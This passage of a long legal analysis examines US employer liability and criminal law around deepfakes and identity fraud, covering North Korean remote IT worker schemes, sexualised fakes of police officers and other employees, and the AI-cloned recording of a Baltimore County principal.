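| Charge | Conduct it covers here | Who faced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Lying to employers to obtain jobs and wages | Chapman and both Wangs admitted conspiracy |
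| Identity theft | Using real people's names, Social Security numbers and other details | Chapman admitted the aggravated offence; Kejia Wang admitted conspiracy |
| Money laundering | Moving wages to conceal their source or keep the scheme going | Chapman and both Wangs admitted conspiracy |
| Damage to computers | Putting remote-access software on employers' laptops | Alleged against Zhenxing Wang and three defendants abroad |
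| Sanctions offence | Wilfully exporting services to North Korea without a licence | Alleged against four defendants abroad |

The sanctions offence is the hardest of these to prove against an American who hosts laptops, because prosecutors must show a wilful violation. Chapman claimed not to know that a sanctioned country was involved, according to Fortune (2025). The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024) lists her original charges, which included the unlawful employment of foreign workers but no sanctions count. Fraud charges avoid the problem because a facilitator who knows that the employer has been lied to can be guilty without knowing which government receives the money.

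Identity theft charges become more complicated when people lend their own names. Tucker (2024) reports in *Thousands of North Koreans stole Americans’ identities and took remote-work tech jobs* that prosecutors accused Minh Phuong Vong, of Maryland, of getting a job that workers overseas then did while posing as him. Vong later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Several federal appeals courts have held that using another person's identity for a crime can be identity theft even if that person agreed, but the charge does not fit someone who used only his own identity.

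Chapman's scheme created false tax liabilities for more than 35 of the people whose identities the workers stole. One person could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number, Fortune reported.

Clean-up cost more than the impostor's wages at all three companies for which the Wang indictment gives both figures. One of them, a California software company, paid about $199,000 to a worker posing as "Thomas H.", then lost about $282,000 to legal fees, network repairs and other costs. The scheme cost its victims at least $3 million, but the judge ordered Kejia Wang to pay $29,236 in restitution, less than 1% of that sum. The two men also had to forfeit $600,000 to the government, which can pass forfeited money to victims but does not have to.

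### The employer's exposure to sanctions

An employer deceived in this way has also paid a sanctioned government. Violating sanctions is a crime only if it is wilful, but the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can impose a civil penalty on a company that neither knew nor had reason to know whom it was paying. In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation was the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. OFAC could treat every salary payment as a separate violation.

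OFAC is unlikely to demand close to the maximum penalty from an employer that took reasonable care. Its guidelines consider what the company knew, its compliance measures and its cooperation, and voluntarily reporting a violation usually halves the starting penalty. Prosecutors in the Chapman and Wang cases treated the employers as victims. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that the Treasury's sanctions of 28 October 2026 targeted people accused of laundering the workers' pay. Still, leniency is at OFAC's discretion, and an employer that keeps paying a worker after it suspects the truth loses its best argument for leniency.

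An employer remains at risk after dismissing the worker. In the Missouri case, the worker posing as "M.A." demanded $10,000 from the Oregon company and threatened to publish its confidential information. The company refused, he published it, and the company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Paying might have prevented that loss, but it would have sent more money to North Korea after the company had good reason to be suspicious. Final pay is also a problem, because state law normally requires an employer to pay a dismissed worker's earned wages, while federal sanctions prohibit the payment without a licence.

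### Why ordinary identity checks fail

American employers must complete Form I-9 for each new employee to confirm the person's identity and permission to work. They must accept documents that reasonably appear genuine and relate to the person presenting them. Immigration law punishes employers for hiring an unauthorised worker only if they knew the worker was unauthorised, so it protects an employer deceived by a good forgery. That protection does not extend to sanctions penalties from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

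The false "Thomas H." supplied a fake California licence and Social Security card, then signed the form under penalty of perjury. E-Verify, a federal system that compares the details on the form with government records, may not detect this fraud because the stolen details belong to a real person with permission to work. Its photo comparison covers passports and some immigration documents but not driver's licences. Commercial background checks have a similar weakness. Members of the Wang group had used one such service to check more than 700 Americans whose identities they might use.

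Since August 2023, employers enrolled in E-Verify have been able to inspect documents over live video. A live face change would help a fraudster most during this inspection, because it could make the worker resemble the photograph on someone else's genuine passport. It is less useful where the employer never makes the check. According to the Justice Department, Chapman's workers often found jobs through staffing companies. The agency that employs a temporary worker normally completes the form, not the company where the person works.

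### Data breaches and government contracts

Every US state requires organisations to notify people when an unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of personal data about them. If a worker obtained a password by fraud and copied customer records for someone else, the employer has only a weak argument that no breach occurred because it issued the password. Many of these laws exempt employees who access data in good faith for their employer's purposes, but that exemption would be difficult to claim here. The FBI warns that North Korean workers almost always take data, since most must record their screens to prove that they are working. An employer that discovers such a worker therefore needs to find out what appeared on the screen as well as what the worker downloaded.

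Defence contractors have stricter duties. Over about six weeks in early 2024, a California company developing AI-powered equipment hired three workers from the Wang scheme under different stolen names. One member of the group downloaded files marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of military technology. Giving a foreign national access to such data can count as an export even if the data stays on a server in the United States, and the State Department can impose civil penalties without proving intent. A company must notify the department immediately if it knows or has reason to know that controlled data has gone to North Korea or China.

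Defence contractors must generally report a cyber incident affecting protected military information within 72 hours. Many federal contractors must use E-Verify. A contractor that bills the government for staff it knows are ineligible, or recklessly ignores signs that they are, could face a claim for triple damages under the False Claims Act. An honest mistake is not enough for that claim, so the outcome could depend on the contractor's records of its hiring checks.

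### Legal limits on stricter checks

An employer could use software to compare an applicant's face with an identity document and look for signs of a deepfake. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act applies if the software scans the geometry of a face or creates a voiceprint. Before collecting either, a company must explain why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and obtain a written release, which is not required for an ordinary video interview.

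Applicants can sue without proving harm beyond the violation itself. The statute allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so an employer that negligently scanned 2,000 applicants without releases could owe $2 million. Under an August 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. Maryland's narrower rule prohibits employers from using facial recognition in an interview unless the applicant signs a waiver. Neither law bans the checks, and an impostor can sign the form like any other applicant, so the burden of complying is mainly administrative.

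Discrimination law restricts whom an employer checks and what it asks for. An employer that demands extra proof only from applicants who look East Asian or have Korean names risks a claim for race or national origin discrimination. Checking everyone at the same stage is safer, though applicants may still have a claim if the identity-checking software wrongly rejects one group more often than others. The FBI warns that aggressive controls could exclude qualified people and that lists of suspicious names may penalise victims of identity theft.

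As the FBI suggests, requiring a US passport can make fraud harder, partly because E-Verify can compare the photograph. But an employer that insists on a passport may be discriminating unlawfully, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. Employees normally have the right to choose which acceptable documents to show for Form I-9. Many citizens have no passport, and permanent residents and refugees cannot get a US one.

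### When the applicant does the job and steals nothing

No federal statute specifically prohibits changing one's face or voice in a job interview. State laws against forged digital likenesses generally protect an identifiable real person, as does identity theft law, so they do not help an employer deceived by an invented face. An applicant who invents an identity will often commit an offence later by submitting false documents or a false Social Security number, but a freelancer working abroad may never have to provide either.

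Wire fraud law can apply even if the applicant does excellent work. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a painting contractor won public work in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions and held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants intended to cause the client economic loss. By the same reasoning, delivering good software is not a defence for an applicant who obtained wages through an important lie.

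The outcome therefore depends on what the altered face conceals. If it lets a more skilled friend take the interview, or hides the fact that the applicant lives in a sanctioned country, the lie clearly matters to the employer. But suppose a 58-year-old programmer applies under her own name, with accurate qualifications, and uses a filter to look 35. The employer would struggle to argue that her apparent age mattered to its decision, because federal law prohibits it from rejecting her for being too old. An applicant who softens an accent or hides a facial scar could make a similar argument. Criminal law probably does not cover these cases, and there are good reasons not to extend it to them.

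Employers can reduce the uncertainty themselves by asking applicants to confirm that they are not using software that changes their face or voice. A false answer would give the employer a clear reason to withdraw an offer or dismiss the worker, and could help prove intent if the deception turned out to be more serious. The question should allow for disability, since some applicants cannot speak without a synthetic voice and the employer may have to accommodate them.

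## Sexualised fakes of police officers and other employees

When employees share a sexual fake of a colleague, their employer may be sued, even if no manager made or shared the image. In *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*, a jury awarded a police captain $4 million because her department did too little about a nude photo that officers wrongly believed showed her. The California Court of Appeal upheld the award on 23 May 2025.

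### The photo in the Los Angeles Police Department

Lillian Carranza led the Los Angeles Police Department's Commercial Crimes Division, which had about 100 employees. According to the opinion in *Carranza v. City of Los Angeles*, reproduced on FindLaw, her lawyer told her in November 2018 that a photo of a topless woman resembling her was circulating in the department. She immediately reported it to the city agency that handles harassment complaints. In December a detective told her he had seen three uniformed officers, one of them a supervisor, looking at the photo and making lewd comments about her. He also said he heard people talking about it everywhere he went.

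Carranza asked the department to tell its staff that the woman in the photo was not her and that sharing it was misconduct. The police chief, Michel Moore, agreed that it was misconduct but decided against a message because he feared it would lead a workforce of 13,000 to look for the photo and could disrupt the investigation. Nobody told Carranza about his decision. She spent Christmas Eve night in hospital with high blood pressure and palpitations, and doctors later diagnosed major depression, anxiety and a panic disorder.

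By August 2019 the department had confirmed that the photo had circulated as a picture of Carranza. It never identified the person responsible and disciplined no one. Carranza sued only the city, under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). The jury awarded her $1.5 million for past distress and $2.5 million for future distress. With her lawyers' and experts' fees, the city owed about $4.64 million.

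### Why second-hand knowledge was enough

On appeal, the city argued that Carranza had not experienced harassment herself. She had testified that nobody at work joked to her about the photo or harassed her directly. The jury also heard about only two conversations in which she learned of the photo, one with her lawyer and one with the detective. The trial judge had not let her describe how she heard about other incidents.

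Under FEHA, sexual harassment must be unwelcome, occur because of the victim's sex, and be severe or pervasive enough to change her working conditions. The court held that what colleagues do in an employee's absence can meet this test if she learns of it. Carranza reasonably believed that dozens or even hundreds of officers were sharing the photo, and the department's failure to tell them to stop added to her distress. She had trouble concentrating and dreaded speaking in public, which was part of her job.

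The court relied partly on *Abbt v. City of Houston* (2022), in which a federal appeals court let a firefighter's harassment claim proceed. She had learned that two colleagues had stolen an intimate video of her and watched it repeatedly. She was not present when they watched it and did not know how far it had spread.

Despite *Carranza*, another employee in the same position could lose. The appeal judges asked only whether a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, and two of the 12 jurors did not find the harassment severe or pervasive. In 2019, California also made such claims easier to win. A federal court applying Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, might require more.

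### Why *Carranza* is not a deepfake ruling

The opinion describes a "look-alike" photo of a woman with features similar to Carranza's, especially the eyes, and does not mention AI or any editing. Lawyers nevertheless often cite the case as a decision about AI. Kelley and Asghar, in *Deepfakes in the Workplace*, describe the picture as AI-generated. This idea may have come from the Los Angeles Times' *$4-million verdict for LAPD captain over fake nude photo shared by cops*, which reported in 2022 that someone had digitally altered the woman's face to resemble Carranza's. *Artificial Intelligence And Workplace Harassment* (2025), by the law firm Kronick, acknowledges that the case does not discuss deepfakes but suggests that the photo had the characteristics of one.

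The photo could have been a deepfake, since face-swapping software was already available in 2018. It could also have been a genuine photo of another woman with a false name attached. The investigator tried to get the file's metadata, which might have helped settle the question, but needed the device the file came from.

The ruling is still a strong precedent for deepfake victims. The court's reasoning depended on what officers believed the picture showed, what they said about it and how the department responded, and none of this would change if software had made the picture. The difference between a look-alike and a deepfake matters more under statutes written for synthetic images, which probably don't cover an unaltered photo of a look-alike, however harmful.

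### Two lawsuits that do involve AI

Collin Overend Pearson, a gay Washington State Patrol trooper with about 19 years' service, sued the state and two officers on 19 December 2025. According to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, the complaint alleges that agency personnel made an AI-generated video that month of Pearson and another uniformed trooper kissing, with a voice saying "this is SWAT training, no homo." The complaint also alleges years of discrimination, including an unlawful entry into his home and an investigation that revealed his sexuality to colleagues. The agency declined to comment.

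Kelley and Asghar attribute the video to a supervisor, but KIRO 7 and Johnson, in *An AI deepfake was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*, report only that the complaint blames agency personnel. Whether a supervisor made it could affect the outcome, because employers are more readily liable for what supervisors do.

Bree Smith (full name Bree Smith Friedrichs), a television meteorologist, sued Scripps Media, the owner of Nashville's NewsChannel 5, in federal court on 29 December 2025. She alleges that the station failed to act over deepfakes that put her face on sexual images. According to the Nashville Scene, she also alleges years of sexist abuse by a male colleague, retaliation after she complained and unequal treatment of women. NewsChannel 5 responded that it had investigated her concerns thoroughly and that the suit "is without merit".

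It is unclear whether Smith's colleagues had anything to do with the images. Werner, Sterba and Darcy, three lawyers writing for human resources staff, describe a claim that the station should have disciplined employees who circulated them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) instead describes anonymous images and scammers who used Smith's likeness to defraud viewers. In 2025 she told Tennessee legislators that her employer had said "nothing could be done" and that the images were not illegal. But The Tennessean's *Bree Smith, NewsChannel 5 failed to get semi-nude deepfakes removed* (2025) reported that both Smith and the station had difficulty getting them taken down. If the station did try, that would help its defence.

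Both suits were ongoing in the first half of 2026, according to Werner and colleagues. They also describe an earlier case in which five employees of The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, alleged that a superior had used photos taken at work and from social media to make explicit deepfakes of them. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the employer's liability.

### Supervisors, co-workers and strangers

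The employer's liability depends largely on who harassed the employee. The table compares the usual rules under Title VII and FEHA.

| Question | Title VII | California's FEHA |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor harasses an employee and also fires, demotes or similarly penalises them as part of it | The employer is liable | The employer is liable |
| A supervisor harasses an employee without such a penalty | The employer is liable unless it took reasonable care and the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure | The employer is liable |
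| A co-worker harasses an employee | The employer is liable if it knew or should have known and did not respond reasonably | The employer is liable if it knew or should have known and did not take immediate and appropriate corrective action |
| An outsider harasses an employee | Many courts use the co-worker test; the federal appeals court covering Tennessee requires intent | The co-worker test applies, taking account of the employer's control over the outsider |
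| Can the employee sue the harasser personally? | No | Yes |
| Is there a limit on damages for distress? | $50,000 to $300,000 depending on the employer's size, including punitive damages | No |

In *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), the Supreme Court defined a supervisor under Title VII as someone with the power to make significant decisions about the victim's job, such as dismissal or promotion. A shift leader who assigns daily tasks usually does not qualify. California's definition is broader and can include someone who uses independent judgement to direct the victim's work. One of the officers looking at the photo was a supervisor, but not Carranza's, so her case came under the co-worker test.

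Title VII also caps damages. If Carranza had sued only under that law, she could have received at most $300,000 for her distress, or 7.5% of what the jury awarded.

Smith's case may depend on who circulated the images. In *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held that an employer is liable under Title VII for harassment by a customer only if the employer intended it. If anonymous strangers online circulated the images, the same reasoning would probably leave Smith little chance of holding the station liable for the images alone, although she could still succeed on what she says happened inside the newsroom. If colleagues circulated them, she would only have to show that the station responded unreasonably to harassment it knew or should have known about.

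### What the employer knew and what it did

An employer normally has notice of harassment once an employee complains through its official procedure or tells a manager responsible for acting on complaints. It can also have notice without a complaint if the harassment is so widespread that a reasonable employer would have discovered it. Los Angeles could hardly deny that it knew after Carranza had complained to the city agency and emailed the head of internal affairs.

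Pearson could have more trouble with timing. His lawyer told Johnson that an earlier legal claim had put the state on notice to stop the mistreatment. But that claim preceded the video, which appeared in the same month that Pearson sued, so the state can argue that it had at most 19 days to respond before he sued. Pearson's better argument is that the video continued a pattern the agency already knew about.

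Corrective action must be reasonably likely to stop the harassment, so an investigation may not be enough while the image is still spreading. Carranza had told the head of internal affairs that "simply investigating" would not stop hundreds or thousands of employees. The jury found that the city had failed to take immediate corrective action. The city did not contest that finding on appeal, so the Court of Appeal did not decide whether the department had to send the message she wanted.

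The department had other options, though Moore's worry about drawing attention to the photo was reasonable. One watch commander, Lieutenant Amira Eppolito, spoke to about 30 officers and two or three sergeants after seeing a group looking at the photo. She asked how many had seen "compromising" photos of women in the department, and more than half raised their hands. She told them this was an inappropriate way to treat a colleague. Commanders across the city could have held similar briefings without naming Carranza. The Los Angeles Times reported that Moore had also messaged all staff in 2021 about a racist meme an officer had shared. He testified that the meme was different because it threatened public trust in the police.

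In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued guidance that listed sharing sexual deepfakes as an example of harassment. Kelley and Asghar rely on this guidance, but the EEOC voted to rescind it in January 2026, so it is less useful than many articles suggest. The vote did not make such conduct lawful, because the guidance had never bound the courts and Title VII has not changed. But employers can no longer treat the document as the agency's position and should look to court decisions instead.

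### Fakes that employees make or share off duty

An employer may be liable for a deepfake that an employee makes at home on a personal phone and sends to colleagues in a private group, if the image affects the victim's work. *Okonowsky v. Garland* (2024) concerned a lieutenant at a federal prison who ran an Instagram page with sexually demeaning posts, some about a prison psychologist. A trial judge mostly disregarded the posts because they were made outside the workplace. The federal appeals court for California and other western states reversed that decision, partly because colleagues followed the page and discussed it at work.

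The employer's duty usually begins when it knows, or should know, that off-duty conduct has reached the workplace. It can then interview staff, order them not to share the image and discipline those responsible. It does not have to monitor every private account to avoid liability. Robert Szyba, an employment lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, said that off-duty conduct "is very hard to control". The Los Angeles investigators had the same difficulty when an officer who had been present when colleagues shared the photo refused to hand over his personal phone.

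### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes a crime

Harassment law gives an employee a claim against the employer but does not require anyone to remove an image from the internet. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 applies to the people who publish intimate images and the platforms that host them. It covers real images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is, roughly, an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with technology and that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from an authentic one.

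For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent. They must also prove that the defendant intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the publication caused it. The offence does not cover matters of public concern or anything the person voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate offence.

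Making a forgery is not a crime under the Act unless the maker publishes it or threatens to. An employee who generates a nude image of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop has therefore not committed this offence. The Act also exempts someone who forwards an image to human resources in good faith to report it.

The first conviction came in April 2026, against an Ohio man who had used AI to make intimate images of adults and children in his neighbourhood. His 15-year prison sentence is far above the maximum for a single count under the Act, so it is a poor guide to the sentence for a workplace offence involving one adult.

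### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also provide a way to report such images and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The request must be written and signed, identify the image, and include contact details and a good-faith statement that the person depicted did not consent. Only that person or someone acting for them can make the request, so an employer needs the employee's authorisation.

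A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for users' content, such as a social network. Sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images are also covered. The definition excludes email providers, internet access providers, and sites that consist mainly of material chosen by the operator and offer comments or chat only as an incidental feature. This last exclusion usually applies to newspapers' websites.

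The FTC enforces the removal duty, and the Act does not allow victims to sue a platform for ignoring a request. On 20 May 2026, the day after the duty took effect, Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC tells victims to report a platform to the agency if it has not acted within 48 hours. A report can lead to enforcement, but the FTC decides which cases to pursue.

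The Act might not have helped Smith even if it had applied while she was at the station. The Independent's *TV meteorologist says colleague told her she only had her job* describes images of her face on "semi-nude" bodies. The Act applies only if an image shows sexually explicit conduct or certain uncovered parts of the body, including a woman's nipples. A convincing fake of a presenter in underwear may be humiliating and useful to a scammer without meeting that definition.

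### The DEFIANCE Act and claims against individual colleagues

Congress has considered the DEFIANCE Act, which would let someone depicted in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without consent. The victim could also sue people who asked for and received the image, or kept it intending to share it. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. The victim would have ten years to sue and could ask to use a pseudonym.

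The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*, 2026). If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

The bill's main advantage for employees is that they could sue the colleague who made the image, even if that colleague never published it. The victim would still have to identify that person, which the Los Angeles police failed to do in nine months. An employer that neither made nor shared the deepfake would not be liable under the bill, so someone in Carranza's position would still need harassment law to recover money from the city.

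### Humiliating fakes that these laws miss

Suppose warehouse staff resent their manager for cutting overtime. One of them makes a realistic video of him drunk and weeping at his desk, and dozens of colleagues share it. The table compares this video with the fakes in the three lawsuits.

| Fake | Harassment claim against the employer | Federal removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nude photo falsely said to show Carranza | Succeeded | Doubtful if it was an unaltered photo of another woman |
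| Video of Pearson kissing another trooper | Possible, because it allegedly mocked his sexual orientation | No, because kissing is not an intimate depiction under the Act |
| Smith's face on semi-nude bodies | Stronger if colleagues circulated the images | Depends on what the images show |
| Warehouse manager drunk and weeping | Unlikely, because the motive was resentment over pay | No |

Title VII and FEHA prohibit harassment based on protected characteristics, such as sex, race or religion. FEHA also covers disability, as does the federal Americans with Disabilities Act. These laws don't prohibit mockery unrelated to a protected characteristic. The manager might have a harassment claim if the video had changed his skin colour or given him a disability to mock him, which Kelley and Asghar give as examples of possible harassment. As it is, he might sue the maker for defamation if viewers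 thought the video was real, or for intentionally causing emotional distress. The distress claim requires extreme and outrageous conduct, which is a high standard, and workers' compensation law often prevents employees from bringing such claims against their employer.

The manager's employer can still discipline whoever made the fake. Werner and colleagues recommend a policy that treats creating or distributing deepfakes as serious misconduct. The policy should cover all humiliating fakes, because limiting it to sexual images or protected characteristics would leave the same gap as the law. It would not normally give the manager a right to compensation.

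The 48-hour duty probably does not cover even the most explicit image in a company's internal chat, because a private workspace does not serve the public. Posting the image there might still be a crime, but the Act does not define "publish", and a defendant could argue that the word does not cover a message to a few colleagues. In practice, the victim depends on the employer, which can delete the image from its own system after securing a copy as evidence, but not from a group chat on employees' personal phones. The service that runs that chat may be a covered platform, but it may be unable to find the image if only the participants can decrypt the messages.

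## False recordings put before a school system and a court

Laws on intimate images do not cover an audio clip that makes an employee sound racist, and the employee often has no harassment claim either. Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, lost his post over such a clip in January 2024. Prosecutors said that Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made it with AI. Darien received a four-month jail sentence for disturbing school operations.

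### The recording and the investigation

The clip began circulating on 17 January 2024 and seemed to capture Eiswert making racist and antisemitic remarks in private. About 30 minutes before it appeared on social media, someone emailed it to two teachers under the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". One Instagram account that shared it had 261,000 followers (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025, *‘Life will never be the same’*). The school system removed Eiswert immediately. He received threats, angry callers inundated the front desk, and teachers feared that someone had hidden recording devices around the building.

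Eiswert told detectives the same day that he thought the clip was AI-generated and that he suspected Darien. The two had discussed not renewing Darien's contract. Darien had also allegedly authorised a $1,916 payment to his roommate, a basketball coach, for work the roommate had not done, as WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system, employee who used AI* reports.

Police linked the email account to Darien. Catalin Grigoras, a media forensics specialist at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI generation in the audio and concluded that someone had then added background noise to make it more realistic. Detectives needed nine months to get into Darien's phone. They learned that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", paid for a subscription to a cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023.

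Police arrested Darien in April 2024. A year later he entered an Alford plea, in which he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt. In November 2026 a federal judge gave him a much longer sentence, 20 years, for sexually exploiting boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

### Why the conviction rested on disturbing a school

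Darien's original charges also included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, but the plea deal covered only one misdemeanour, Newsday reported. Maryland law prohibits wilfully disturbing the orderly conduct of a school's activities, administration or classes. The maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $2,500 fine, and Darien received four months in jail.

The offence concerns the school rather than the person imitated, so prosecutors could rely on the phone calls, the extra police and the frightened staff without having to prove any damage to Eiswert's reputation. But its wording does not distinguish a fake from a genuine recording that exposes a racist principal and causes the same uproar. Free speech law would probably protect someone who released a genuine recording.

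Scott Shellenberger, the county's chief prosecutor, told The Baltimore Banner that his office had searched the law books and realised "there's nothing there" before it found this charge. He said the office would have had no clear way to prosecute the recording if the victim had not been a school principal. Maryland's identity fraud law did not fit well because it covered people who assumed someone else's identity to gain something of value, escape a debt or avoid prosecution, and Darien's apparent motive was revenge.

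Prosecutors might also have been able to charge Darien under a Maryland law that generally makes it a felony to record a private conversation without everyone's consent. If he secretly recorded the 2023 conversation himself, that could have been a crime regardless of what he did with the audio. The reported charges do not include this offense, and it would not cover a fraudster who cloned a voice from a public speech.

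Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor at George Washington University, saw no need for a new statute. He told The Baltimore Banner that splicing words together with a tape recorder would raise the same issues. He is right that the technology made little legal difference, but his comparison suggests that the gap in the law is older than AI. Shellenberger would have had the same problem with a spliced tape of a hospital manager.

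The school offence is also an uncertain substitute because its breadth is controversial. Alexander (2025), in *Call to Stop Criminalizing Youth Behavior Through House Bill 615*, criticises its use against students for conduct as minor as a verbal disagreement or roaming the halls. Legislators could exempt students and keep the offence for adults like Darien, but it still would not apply outside education.

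### What Eiswert would have had to prove for defamation

Eiswert sued on 7 January 2025. He brought defamation claims against Darien and two teachers who had shared the clip, and accused the school system of negligence and of violating his contractual and fair-procedure rights. The case later moved to federal court, where a judge wrote that he understood it "has resolved", according to The Baltimore Banner. No court ruled on the claims. The settlement terms are not in the court records and the school system would not disclose them, so it is unknown whether Eiswert received any money or who paid it.

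In Maryland, a defamation plaintiff must prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, that the defendant was legally at fault, and that harm resulted. A fake recording can meet the first requirement even if its maker writes nothing about the victim, because it falsely presents the victim as having said the words in it. The Supreme Court recognised in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that an invented quotation can damage the reputation of the person it is attributed to.

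The main dispute would have been over fault. A private person usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless, but a public official has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true. A Maryland appeals court treated a high school principal as a public official in *Kapiloff v. Dunn* (1975), though courts in some other states have disagreed.

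Under that standard, Eiswert had a strong claim against Darien, who would have known the clip was fake if he made it. The teachers could say they believed it. Carelessly forwarding a shocking recording is not actual malice, even if a call to the principal would have raised doubts. The teachers might also have relied on Section 230, because it protects users as well as platforms. A victim may therefore be unable to recover damages from the people who spread a deepfake most widely, and the person who made it may be unable to pay.

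Maryland also gives victims only one year to sue for defamation. Eiswert filed ten days before a year had passed since the clip appeared. He had suspected the right person from the first day, but a victim with no suspect could run out of time while police were still investigating.

### When a public employer acts on a fake

The school system did not make the recording, and Darien was probably not doing his job when he used it against his superior, so the system would not automatically be liable for what he did. Eiswert needed to show that the system itself had done something wrong.

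The school system's public statements were cautious. Superintendent Myriam Rogers called the comments "deeply disturbing" but said the system had not verified the recording. Eiswert's union says that within 48 hours it gave the system an expert analysis showing the clip was fake. The lawsuit alleges that Rogers nevertheless refused for months to tell the public that Eiswert had not made the remarks. That may have been unfair, but defamation requires a false statement, and a failure to correct someone else's is hard to sue over. An employer that announces as fact that an employee said the words is much more exposed to a defamation claim. Public employers can face such claims too. In an unrelated case, a federal judge let a dismissed athletics director continue a libel suit, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *Court Permits Title IX Cover-Up/Libel Claims Against Maryland—Baltimore County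 To Continue*.

The negligence claim concerned Darien's hiring. The Banner found at least 29 false claims on four of his job applications, and Eiswert's lawyers said Darien had never held the required teaching certificate. The lawyers would still have had to connect poor vetting to the harm. A school that doesn't check a degree can expect to hire an unqualified teacher, but it is less obvious that the school should expect him to frame his principal. Eiswert says he warned his superiors about Darien's conduct, and those warnings might have helped the claim more because they concerned someone already in a position to retaliate.

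#### Immunity

The law limits damages claims against governments. Maryland's county school boards cannot use immunity to avoid the first $400,000 of a claim, but they usually can above that amount or above their insurance limit. Board employees who act within their jobs, without malice or gross negligence, generally do not have to pay damages themselves. Claims can also fail on procedural grounds. The Baltimore Banner reported that a judge ruled Alexa Sciuto could not sue five state legislators for defamation because she had not properly notified the state, although part of her case against an activist could continue.

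#### Fair procedure

The US Constitution entitles public employees to due process if a law or contract restricts the reasons for dismissing them. Most private employees lack this protection. Under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a public employer must tell such an employee the charges, explain the evidence and let the employee respond before dismissal. For someone accused on the basis of a recording, that should mean a chance to hear it and to offer evidence that it is fake.

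Eiswert had a harder case to make against the school system because it never dismissed him. It put him on leave and later made him principal of a middle school. Courts give employers more freedom to suspend someone during an investigation than to dismiss them, especially if the suspension is paid, and the system had good reason to remove a principal from a school in turmoil while police checked the clip. That reason became weaker once the system had an expert report. His best procedural claim probably concerned the reassignment, if his contract or state law entitled him to return to Pikesville or if the new post was a real demotion.

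Damage to reputation alone does not violate due process. A public employee can demand a hearing to clear their name if the employer publicly makes a false and stigmatising accusation in connection with dismissing or seriously demoting them. Rogers's refusal to vouch for the recording would also help the school system here, because she had not formally accused Eiswert of anything. If he had sued her personally under federal law, she could also have claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate a clearly established right. In 2024 no well-known ruling established how quickly an official had to clear an employee after learning that a recording was probably synthetic.

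### Four state laws applied to Pikesville

Several states have since created offences that focus on the imitation itself. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) fits the Pikesville facts most closely. It applies to anyone who knowingly distributes a forged digital likeness as genuine to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone, or for another unlawful purpose. The distributor must know, or have reason to know, that the likeness is not genuine. Audio counts if it is indistinguishable from a real recording, misrepresents what the imitated person said and is likely to deceive a reasonable listener.

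Emailing the clip to colleagues as a "disturbing recording" presents it as genuine, and a jury could infer intent to harass from the dispute over Darien's contract. A defendant might invoke the exception for "newsworthy, or public interest" matters, since the public has an obvious interest in whether a principal is racist. That argument should fail when the newsworthy event never happened, but the statute does not directly exclude such cases. The teachers would probably not be guilty if they believed the recording was real.

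New Jersey punishes the maker earlier. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40*, enacted as bill A3540, makes it a crime to create deceptive audio or video to commit or further any other offence, or knowing that someone else will use it that way. StateScoop gives online harassment as an example of such an offence. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $30,000 fine. In Darien's case, prosecutors would have to identify another offence, most obviously harassment, and the deepfake law would make that fairly minor charge much more serious.

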